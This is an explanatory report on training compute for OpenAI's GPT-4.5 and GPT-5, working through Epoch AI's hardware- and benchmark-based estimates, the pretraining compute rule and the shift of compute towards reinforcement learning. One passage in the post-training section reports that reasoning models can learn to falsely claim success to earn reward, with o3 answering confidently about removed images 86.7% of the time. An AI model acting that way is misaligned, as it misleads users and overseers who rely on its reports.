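# GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as evidence that compute moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning

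## The two models and the two stages of their training

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and its successor GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Both are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time by predicting what comes next from the text so far. A model's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic that the industry calls compute.

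For most of the history of the GPT series, OpenAI improved its models by using more compute to train them, but GPT-5 appears to be an exception. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on a later stage of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model, so the argument rests on inference, and some of the confusion around it comes from people using the same term for different quantities.

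### The releases

GPT-4.5 was codenamed Orion inside OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it on X on 12 February 2025 as "our last non-chain-of-thought model" (post reproduced in Willison 2025). A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it answers, and GPT-4.5 began its answer without one. Models that have learned to write long chains of thought, largely through reinforcement learning, are called reasoning models.

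Altman promised systems that would think for a long time only when appropriate. This describes how a model behaves and leaves open how large its pretraining run is. Fortune (2025) read more into his remark, taking it to mean that OpenAI would stop building models by scaling up data and network size.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented the model as a "research preview", open at first to subscribers of the most expensive ChatGPT plan and to developers through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. The page *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a price of $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Fortune put this at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and said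 on launch day that it was unsure whether to keep the model in the API. Less than seven weeks later, it announced that it would remove it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 14 July 2025 as the shutdown date and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 as the replacement.

The name GPT-5 covers several models. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a fast model answers most questions and a reasoning model, "GPT-5 thinking", answers the harder ones. A real-time router chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* labels the fast model gpt-5-main. The combined system replaced GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and several other models in ChatGPT. In the API, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 refers only to the reasoning model, which comes in three sizes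 and has a setting for how much it reasons. The full-sized version cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Developers could also use ChatGPT's non-reasoning model under a separate name at the same price.

GPT-4.5 was not strictly the last OpenAI model to answer without reasoning first, although Altman had called it that. Another, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, and the fast model in GPT-5 followed in August.

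GPT-4.5 cost 60 times as much as GPT-5 per input token and 15 times as much per output token. The gap per question is smaller because OpenAI bills the chain of thought as output. A 500-token answer cost 7.5 cents from GPT-4.5 and 5.5 cents from GPT-5 when GPT-5 used 5,000 tokens of reasoning first. The compute a trained model uses to answer is called test-time compute. It grows with the length of the reasoning, and estimates of training compute don't include it.

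The reasoning models o1 and o3 also preceded GPT-5. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, five months before GPT-4.5, and o3 in April 2025, two months after it. Altman's February post had said that o3 would appear only as part of GPT-5, but OpenAI released it separately. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI had been offering reasoning models to the public for almost a year and had tried a very large non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, in between. GPT-5 has also lasted longer than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI scheduled the removal of GPT-5 and o3 from the API for 11 December 2026, sixteen months after GPT-5's launch.

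### Pretraining

Both models began with pretraining. The training program feeds a very large body of text and other data to a model with random weights, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The next token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to grade the predictions. OpenAI calls this unsupervised learning. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't consistently answer questions helpfully.

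Two numbers largely determine the compute of this stage:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it reads during training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The factor of six is the number of operations per weight for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies an input by each weight and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. Tracing the error backwards through the network takes about twice as many, or four per weight, because at each layer the program has to work out how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. Analysts use the rule as an approximation, which leaves out some smaller computations.

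The distinction between active and total weights matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses about 37 billion weights per token out of a much larger total. Its base model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP, where e24 means "times 10 to the power of 24".

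Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training text (D), so a developer can reach the same compute with a larger model or with more text. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, supposed that GPT-4.5 had five times the parameters of GPT-4 and twice the data, and therefore used ten times the compute, but cautioned that no released figures supported this.

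N also matters after training. A finished model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so a bigger model costs more to run. Prices therefore give some indication of size, but only a rough one, because they also depend on the company's profit margin and how efficiently it runs its chips.

### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and GPT-4.5 had plenty of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* names two established methods, both also used for GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a step forward in scaling both pretraining and post-training. GPT-5's post-training differed in amount and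 purpose, because it included a newer sort of reinforcement learning, absent from GPT-4.5, that teaches a model to reason.

OpenAI has not published its algorithm for that, but the methods other developers have described share an outline. One step works as follows.

The developer assembles a batch of tasks, preferably ones whose answers a program can check: a mathematics problem with a known result, say, or a piece of code with tests. The model attempts each task several times. It picks every token partly at random, according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. A grader scores each one, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each score with the average for the same task and changes the weights, making better-than-average attempts more probable and worse-than-average attempts less so. In symbols, the change in the weights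 is proportional to the sum, over all attempts, of

(score − average score) × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt

where the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the attempt's log-probability fastest.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, for an average score of 0.25. The update makes each of the two correct attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each of the six wrong ones less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every attempt's score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Useful tasks are therefore ones the model can solve only some of the time, which is one reason the quality of the base model still matters when most of the attention has moved to reinforcement learning.

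The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch of GPT-5 that reasoning models may learn to claim success falsely because doing so earns reward. When its testers removed the images from a set of questions about images, the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Good tasks with reliable graders take work to build, so a company cannot scale this kind of training just by adding chips.

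Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts. Pretraining uses text that already exists, but here the model has to write each attempt, which can run to thousands of tokens for a hard problem. Each update also changes the model's behavior a little, so the next step generally needs new attempts.

In an illustrative training step with round numbers, a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt, or 160 million tokens in total. Generating them takes 3.2e19 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The update runs forwards and backwards over the same tokens and takes 9.6e19 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the step's FLOP.

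Generation can take up a far larger share of chip time than of calculations. During the update, the chips process all the tokens of an attempt together because the text already exists. During generation, they have to finish one token before starting the next, and they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. When a task involves running code or searching the web, the attempt also has to wait for the tool. All of this gets worse as models get larger. Epoch AI cites the time and compute needed to run a model in its training environments as one reason larger models are harder to post-train.

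Much of the argument about GPT-5 depends on the RL share, which is the compute used for reinforcement learning divided by the total compute of the final training run. Counting FLOP and counting chip-hours can give different shares for the same run. The choice hardly matters for models trained before reasoning models, because their RL share was tiny either way. Epoch AI estimates that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which leaves at most about 1% for reinforcement learning.

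At the launch of GPT-4.5, OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as two complementary ways of scaling. It said pretraining improves breadth of knowledge and intuition, while reasoning improves the ability to handle complex problems in science and logic. To compare these improvements, analysts express each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to raise a benchmark score by the same amount.

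### The hundredfold pattern

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's version numbers roughly indicated how much compute a model used. Lockwood's public notes on large-scale computing excerpt a recorded talk in which OpenAI staff discussed pretraining GPT-4.5. One of them recalled the convention of treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Half a number therefore means a tenfold increase, since two tenfold steps make a hundredfold one. GPT-4.5 fits this convention. In the same talk, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described aiming for another tenfold jump. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who tried the model before release, wrote in notes quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) that it used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4.

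Epoch AI says that training compute has typically grown around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, and notes that GPT-5 departs from this pattern. GPT-5 probably took less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, which would make it the only GPT model to use less than the one before it. Under the earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have used a hundred times the compute of GPT-4. If it used less than GPT-4.5, it used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4.

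The shortfall against the hundredfold mark is the easier of these two departures to explain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year to release a model a hundred times larger every two years, which the analyst in the article thought unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require fivefold growth a year, which he thought ambitious but perhaps feasible. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and a hundredfold step in that time requires capacity to grow almost sevenfold a year. OpenAI could well have missed the mark without changing its method. Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for the drop below GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already managed a run of that size.

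Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at GPT-5, a model many people had expected as early as November 2023. If so, OpenAI gave the name to a later model as a product decision, and the name is not evidence of how much compute that model used.

### Three quantities under one name

"The compute for GPT-5" can mean at least three things, and Epoch AI's judgement of how GPT-5 compares with GPT-4.5 depends on which one is meant.

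| Quantity | What it counts | Epoch AI's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The pretraining and post-training that directly produced the released model | Very likely lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 |
| Development compute of one model | The final run plus the experiments, trial runs and abandoned runs behind that model | Probably higher for GPT-5 |
| R&D compute of a company | All compute spent on developing models over a period, whether or not they reach the public | Higher in 2025 than in 2024 |

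A headline that GPT-5 "used less compute" refers to the top row. It does not mean that OpenAI cut back on computing, which the bottom row covers.

Developing a model can take much more compute than its final training run. In the talk on GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs", which are trial runs meant to expose problems before the final run. These count towards development compute but not the final run's.

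Epoch AI's judgement in the middle row is also weaker than the one above it, because it is inferred from projections that OpenAI's yearly R&D compute spending rose from 2024 to 2025. The yearly totals cover every project in the company, so they are evidence about GPT-5 only if its share of the 2025 total was comparable to GPT-4.5's share of the 2024 total. That may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

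Even for the final training run, it can be unclear which compute to count. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger or stronger one, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4.5, training it partly on data derived from smaller models. For GPT-5, OpenAI's launch posts do not make clear whether the fast model and the reasoning model share a base model. If they do not, the name GPT-5 covers two pretraining runs, and anyone estimating its compute has to specify which one they mean.

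OpenAI has disclosed none of these quantities for either model. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported that the company declined to give details of GPT-4.5's size or the computing resources used to build it. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Both launch posts describe the training hardware only briefly, as Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers.

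Without N and D, outsiders cannot apply the rule for pretraining compute directly, so their estimates are less certain. Epoch AI grades the estimates in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP. It rates its figure for Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, as high-precision because it could work from the parameter count and dataset size. It rates its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative because it had to compare the model with others of roughly known scale. The evidence for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is closer to that for Claude Opus 4. It consists of API prices, the size of OpenAI's clusters at the time, token counts and remarks by OpenAI staff.

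## How much compute GPT-4.5 used, and what it bought

Epoch AI has estimated the compute used to train GPT-4.5 in two ways, one based on the chips and the length of the run, the other on the finished model's test scores. The estimates differ by a factor of three or four, enough to change how surprising GPT-5 looks. The estimate from chips rests on better evidence, though its margin of error is wide.

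### Chips, days and dollars

Epoch AI made the first estimate as part of a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute. For the other models, it calculated FLOP and converted them into dollars, but it estimated GPT-4.5's cost directly because it knew more about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP. The estimate used the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2024), the number of days they ran and the hourly rental price per chip. Epoch gave each a low and a high value, meant as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

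The range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips comes from Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. OpenAI's use of Goodyear is an inference, since Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, a directory entry updated in July 2026, lists OpenAI only as a likely user. The entry gives the site's capacity as equal to 205,000 H100s, but that figure is for 2026 and includes newer chips. The high value of 100,000 is about as large as any site was at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading data centres of mid-2024 held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

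The duration range of 90 to 165 days is based on Epoch AI's view that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The shortest run that fits those months is 93 days, and the longest is 153. The price range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour is set around a general market rate of about $2. The price Microsoft charged OpenAI is not public.

Multiplying these inputs gives the totals below. The totals and the middle column (the geometric mean of each range) are this report's calculations, and the utilisation row is its assumption. The other inputs are Epoch AI's.

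| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |
| Utilisation | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| FLOP | 9e25 | 2.3e26 | 6e26 |

The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty because they require all the inputs to be low at once or high at once. If the inputs vary independently, the 10th and 90th percentiles are closer to $200 million and $750 million for cost, and 1.3e26 and 4e26 for FLOP.

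The FLOP row also depends on each chip's peak speed and on utilisation, the fraction of that peak a run achieves. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large runs usually achieve 30 to 40% of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If OpenAI did some of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, as an H100 allows, each chip could have performed up to twice as many operations, and the FLOP count would be higher for the same hardware. This is one reason to trust the chip-hours more than the FLOP.

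A comparison with GPT-4 supports the middle column. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 2.1e25, also worked out from hardware and duration. The Substack writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, reached almost the same place by three routes:

- Reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and read 13 trillion tokens give 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2e25.
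- Reports that it ran on 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100, for three months at 33% of their peak give 2e25.
- GPT-3 took 3e23, and a hundredfold step from there gives 3e25.

The 2.3e26 FLOP in the middle column is eleven times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. A cruder check compares GPU time. Transformer reports that GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, based on leaked data studied by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It also quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who rates an H100 at about three A100s. GPT-4 therefore took the equivalent of about 800,000 H100-days, and GPT-4.5, in the middle case, took about 7.7 million, again close to ten times as many. Both ratios are consistent with the tenfold increase that OpenAI staff and Andrej Karpathy have described.

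OpenAI's one published number on this is harder to use. In the system card, the safety report released with GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) described the model as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, that measures how much the model got out of each operation, so it doesn't give the total number of operations.

Epoch AI has also given two costs for the run that look inconsistent. In its essay on GPT-5, it imagined "around $200 million" of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5. A footnote to that sentence puts the cost of Grok 4, a reasoning model that Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at around $500 million and adds that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. The $200 million is there to illustrate a hundred-to-one ratio, and any round number would do. As an estimate, it is at the bottom of the likely range. At $2 per chip-hour, it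 buys 100 million chip-hours, enough to run 40,000 chips for 104 days. The footnote's figure is closer to the middle column's $390 million.

### Reading compute off test scores

The list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives GPT-4.5 a quite different figure of 6.4e25 FLOP, which is three times GPT-4's and a little under the lowest case in the table above. Epoch AI marks this figure as low-precision. It used such estimates for models whose developers had said too little to allow a direct calculation.

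Epoch AI first collected scores on standard tests, both for models whose compute it knew and for those it wanted to estimate. For each test it then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores of the known models plotted against their training compute. In a common form of that curve,

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where C is training compute, L is the highest score the curve can reach, and k and m set its steepness and its midpoint. Run backwards, the curve turns a score into a compute estimate:

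log C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (L − score))

Epoch AI did this for every test on which a model with unknown training compute had a score, and took the median of the estimates. As reference points, it used only models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family, because training methods improve and the models whose compute it wanted to estimate were probably more efficient than Llama 3. It excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on test-time compute.

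Epoch AI tested this method by removing known models from the data, estimating their compute from the rest, and comparing the estimates with the true figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24, against a true figure of 1.0e24, and the estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was 2.6e25, against 3.8e25. An average error in either direction would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9e25 and 1.4e26. The middle hardware estimate is 3.6 times this method's estimate of 6.4e25, which is outside the average error but inside the 90% range.

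A score-based estimate of GPT-4.5's compute could be too low for several reasons. The largest model with known compute in that check used only 3.8e25 FLOP, so any higher estimate relies on an untested part of the curve. Estimating compute from scores is also unstable when scores are high. With a ceiling of 100%, a one-point change in score at 90% moves the estimate of log C almost three times as far as it does at 50%. A model that turned compute into test scores less efficiently than the reference models will also look smaller than it was. GPT-4o is listed at 3.8e25 FLOP, which would make GPT-4.5's training run only 1.7 times as large as that of a model sold at a small fraction of its price.

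Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute used for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its benchmark scores, because later models need less compute to reach the same score and the method would therefore give too high a figure. GPT-4.5 came out in the same month, so the same correction would lower its score-based estimate further and widen the gap with the hardware estimate. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 must have scored unusually low for its compute, compared with other models of its date.

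Epoch AI doesn't seem certain of the 6.4e25 figure either. Its note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, though Grok-3's figure of 4.6e26 is about seven times as high. Elsewhere, Epoch AI names Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 1e26. Most of the range that the chips allow for GPT-4.5 is also above 1e26.

The comparison with GPT-5 depends on which estimate is right. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25 FLOP, GPT-5 could have exceeded it with a base model not much bigger than GPT-4o's and a lot of reinforcement learning. If GPT-4.5 used 2.3e26 FLOP, GPT-5 could have used well over 6.4e25 FLOP and still less than GPT-4.5.

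### How OpenAI's team described the run

OpenAI published a recorded talk on pretraining GPT-4.5 in April 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* contains machine-made notes that quote the talk at length. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* is a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs.

One speaker said the project began "basically two years ago or so", when the team knew a big new cluster was coming. According to another remark, work started about a year before the training run. Counting from April 2025, training would have started in roughly spring 2024, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of May. In that first year, the team did large trial runs and checked which improvements held up at larger scale. The machine-learning and systems staff began designing the model and infrastructure together six to nine months before launch. The project took hundreds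 of people and, in one speaker's words, "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

OpenAI wanted a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips for the tenfold increase in compute, so OpenAI trained across several. This weakens the hardware estimate a little, because Epoch AI based its chip count on one site. The speakers did not name any location. If the other clusters were elsewhere, the true number could be above Epoch AI's range, but they may equally have been separate halls at Goodyear.

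Deciphr AI also quotes the team on what went wrong. OpenAI started the run with known problems unresolved, since fixing them all first would have delayed it unreasonably. The hardware was new, and failures were frequent early on but fell sharply later. A single bug in a summation routine in PyTorch, the open-source software OpenAI uses for training, caused a set of faults whose symptoms had seemed unrelated. That explanation had received the fewest votes when the team guessed at the cause. Other changes made mid-run helped more than the team had expected. Interruptions from such failures lower utilisation, which is a reason to favour the lower half of the FLOP range.

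One member of the team said OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained" on the best models it could build. The limit had become data. According to Weights & Biases, the team estimated that language models learn about 100,000 times less from each piece of data than people do. It expected progress to come from many gains in data efficiency of 10% or 20% each, much as earlier progress had come from small gains in using chips efficiently.

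According to Transformer, OpenAI was short of GPUs, and a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's was out of reach. This can be consistent with the remark, since a developer may lack the chips for a hundredfold increase and still find that good text is scarcer than compute at the scale it can manage.

Scarce data also makes the model from a big run more expensive to serve. If the text can't grow tenfold along with the compute, the number of active parameters must grow to make up the difference. Interconnects assumes a split of five times the parameters and twice the data. Applied to the reported figures for GPT-4, that gives 1.4 trillion active parameters and 26 trillion tokens, or 2.2e26 FLOP. This agrees with the hardware estimate, but the agreement isn't evidence for the split, because Interconnects chose the split to give a factor of ten.

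### What the extra pretraining bought

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 mainly with GPT-4o. The table lists the scores from OpenAI's launch post and adds a column for the share of GPT-4o's failures that GPT-4.5 eliminated, which makes tests with different starting points easier to compare.

| Test | What it contains | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 39% |
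| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 38% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 30% |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 19% |
| MMMU | Questions that include images | 69.1% | 74.4% | 17% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Paid freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes to real open-source software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 11% |

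GPT-4.5 improved on every test, most on questions that depend on knowledge and least on programming. Knowledge also improved in OpenAI's safety evaluations, where accuracy on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, rose from 28% to 78% and the share of invented answers fell from 52% to 19%. These results are about what one would expect from a larger model trained on more text.

Human testers noticed less of an improvement, preferring GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the kind of query. Members of the team said in the April discussion that people still liked the model much more than the team had expected.

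METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that an early version of GPT-4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes, and placed it between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 twelve attempts at each of a set of hacking exercises, and it solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at university level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model".

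Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining compute, because the models also differ in post-training, data and method. In an essay, tmychow uses Llama 3 as the nearest public substitute for a controlled test. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Its methods can't have changed much in that time, so differences in score between the models should mostly reflect compute. The essay fits the relation between score and compute, then extends it to ten times GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4.5's score. GPT-4.5 matched the prediction or slightly exceeded it.

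The essay also checks this by starting from GPT-4's own scores and adding the improvement that the Llama relation predicts for the growth in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. It assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year, or 16-fold over two years. Combined with ten times the physical compute, that gives 160 times the effective compute. The result was very similar to that of the first check. The factor of 16 is also compatible with the system card's "more than 10x", read literally.

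The exercise has weak points. It assumes the step in compute was tenfold. If it was threefold, as the score-based estimate implies, GPT-4.5 comfortably beat the trend. The biggest Llama model used 3.8e25 FLOP, so the trend line has to extend to more than six times that amount. A commenter on the essay added that post-training has become more effective, and perhaps more closely aimed at the tests in question, so nobody can separate its effects from those of pretraining without access to the base models.

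The Llama result also helps to explain the low figure on Epoch AI's list. The Llama line predicts roughly GPT-4.5's scores from 2.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI instead estimates compute from scores, and its curve gives only 6.4e25 FLOP for the same scores. That curve leaves out models less efficient than Llama 3 and includes some that are more efficient. If this explanation is right, GPT-4.5 was about as efficient as Llama 3 and much less efficient than models trained with the best recipes of its day. Both methods have errors, so this explanation is only plausible.

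### On trend and still a disappointment

OpenAI's leaders believed GPT-4.5 vindicated scaling. Mark Chen, a head of research there, told the newsletter Big Technology that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Most outsiders disagreed. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) wrote that the launch only highlighted OpenAI's struggle to stay ahead.

Both views can be right, because they use different baselines. On a scaling trend, which relates a model's performance to its compute, the natural comparison for GPT-4.5 is the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but users compared it with the models they could already buy. tmychow considers this the main reason for the disappointment. OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so nobody saw the whole improvement at once.

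By the essay's numbers, better methods contributed a factor of 16 to the 160-fold growth in effective compute, and smaller models could use those methods too. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. Returns to compute are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase adds a similar amount, so a 16-fold increase gives slightly more than half the gain of a 160-fold increase. By the time GPT-4.5 arrived, cheaper models may already have delivered about half of its improvement over GPT-4. The rest required a training run ten times larger, at a far higher price.

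In the launch table, the remaining gain was also smallest in programming, where OpenAI was losing to Anthropic. Reasoning models had already moved ahead in mathematics and code (the small o3-mini scored 87.3% on the AIME problems), while GPT-4.5 had a useful advantage in knowledge and manner. You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" for the company. He was inferring OpenAI's view, but the launch scores make the inference easy to believe.

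## How much compute GPT-5 used, and how it was divided

Public evidence pointed to a likely training site and dates for GPT-4.5, but not for GPT-5, so outsiders can't estimate GPT-5's compute by multiplying chips by days. They also can't use Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores, because it doesn't cover reasoning models. Estimates have to rely on the size of the finished model and guesses about the data OpenAI trained it on.

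### The estimate

In a thread of posts in autumn 2025, Epoch AI estimated from GPT-5's price and speed that it has about 100 billion active parameters. It assumed that OpenAI pretrained the model on at least 30 trillion tokens. The rule for pretraining compute then gives a minimum of 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion, or 1.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate for pretraining was higher, at 3e25 FLOP, which for a model of this size means about 50 trillion tokens. It estimated that reinforcement learning (RL) used 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining. Its median estimate for the whole training run was 5e25 FLOP, and it thought the total was probably below 1e26.

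A total of 5e25 FLOP is about 2.4 times GPT-4's compute and a little over a fifth of the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. That total was typical for a leading model of the period. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The total is unusual only compared with the old naming pattern, which Transformer estimates would have required 1e27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, over thirty times Epoch AI's median.

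Outsiders can check GPT-5's parameter count better than the other inputs to a compute estimate. GPT-5 launched at half the input price of GPT-4o and the same output price, so if OpenAI's profit margins were similar, GPT-5 is probably no bigger than GPT-4o. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* also treats models of similar cost as probably similar in size.

Margins may have changed, however, and chip costs are low enough to allow a much larger model. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2e17 operations to read a million tokens. An H100 working at 8-bit precision and 60% of its peak speed does that in under three minutes, which costs about 9 cents at $2 an hour. OpenAI charged $1.25, or $0.625 for customers willing to wait. At the lower price, it would have broken even on input with about 670 billion active parameters. Price alone therefore rules out few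 model sizes, and the figure of 100 billion relies on the comparison with other models.

Speed is a similar kind of evidence. Large models tend to write slowly, but a provider can make any model faster by serving fewer customers at once on each chip, which costs more per customer.

### From a ratio to a share

If RL takes r times the compute of pretraining, its share of the final run is r / (1 + r). Epoch AI's range for r, from 0.1 to 2, therefore gives an RL share between 9% and 67%. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.45, which gives a share of 31%. All of these shares are far above the roughly 1% that was normal before reasoning models, but the range is too wide to show whether pretraining or RL used more of the compute in GPT-5's final run.

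By a rough reconstruction, such a range could come from one or two tenfold increases in RL compute. RL started at around 1% of pretraining compute, and o3 used ten times the training compute of o1. One tenfold increase from 1% gives 10%, and a second gives 100%. But a footnote in Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that compute for this kind of training can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it could have grown more than 500-fold in the eleven months between the preview of o1 and GPT-5, from 1% of pretraining compute to five times as much as pretraining. A ceiling of 200% therefore assumes that something slowed the growth, and the same footnote suggests that the limit is how quickly developers can build environments for the model to practise in.

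Subtracting the median for pretraining (3e25) from the median for the total (5e25) gives an unreliable figure for RL compute. The difference is 2e25, or 40% of the total, but if each median is right to one digit, rounding alone means it could be anything from 1e25 to 3e25.

A deeper problem is that the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians of its parts, because the middle case for pretraining may not be the middle case for the total. The table shows two hypothetical sets of beliefs, A and B, each with three equally likely cases, in units of 1e25 FLOP. Every case falls within Epoch AI's range for the ratio.

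| | A: pretraining | A: RL | A: total | B: pretraining | B: RL | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Case 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Case 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Median | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Sets A and B both reproduce Epoch AI's two medians exactly, and subtracting one median from the other gives 2e25 for RL in both. But the median for RL is 1e25 in A and 3e25 in B, so an RL estimate has to start from the range for the ratio.

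### What would bring GPT-5 level with GPT-4.5

The total compute is 6 × N × D × (1 + r). The next table varies N, D and r, and gives r, the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, as a percentage.

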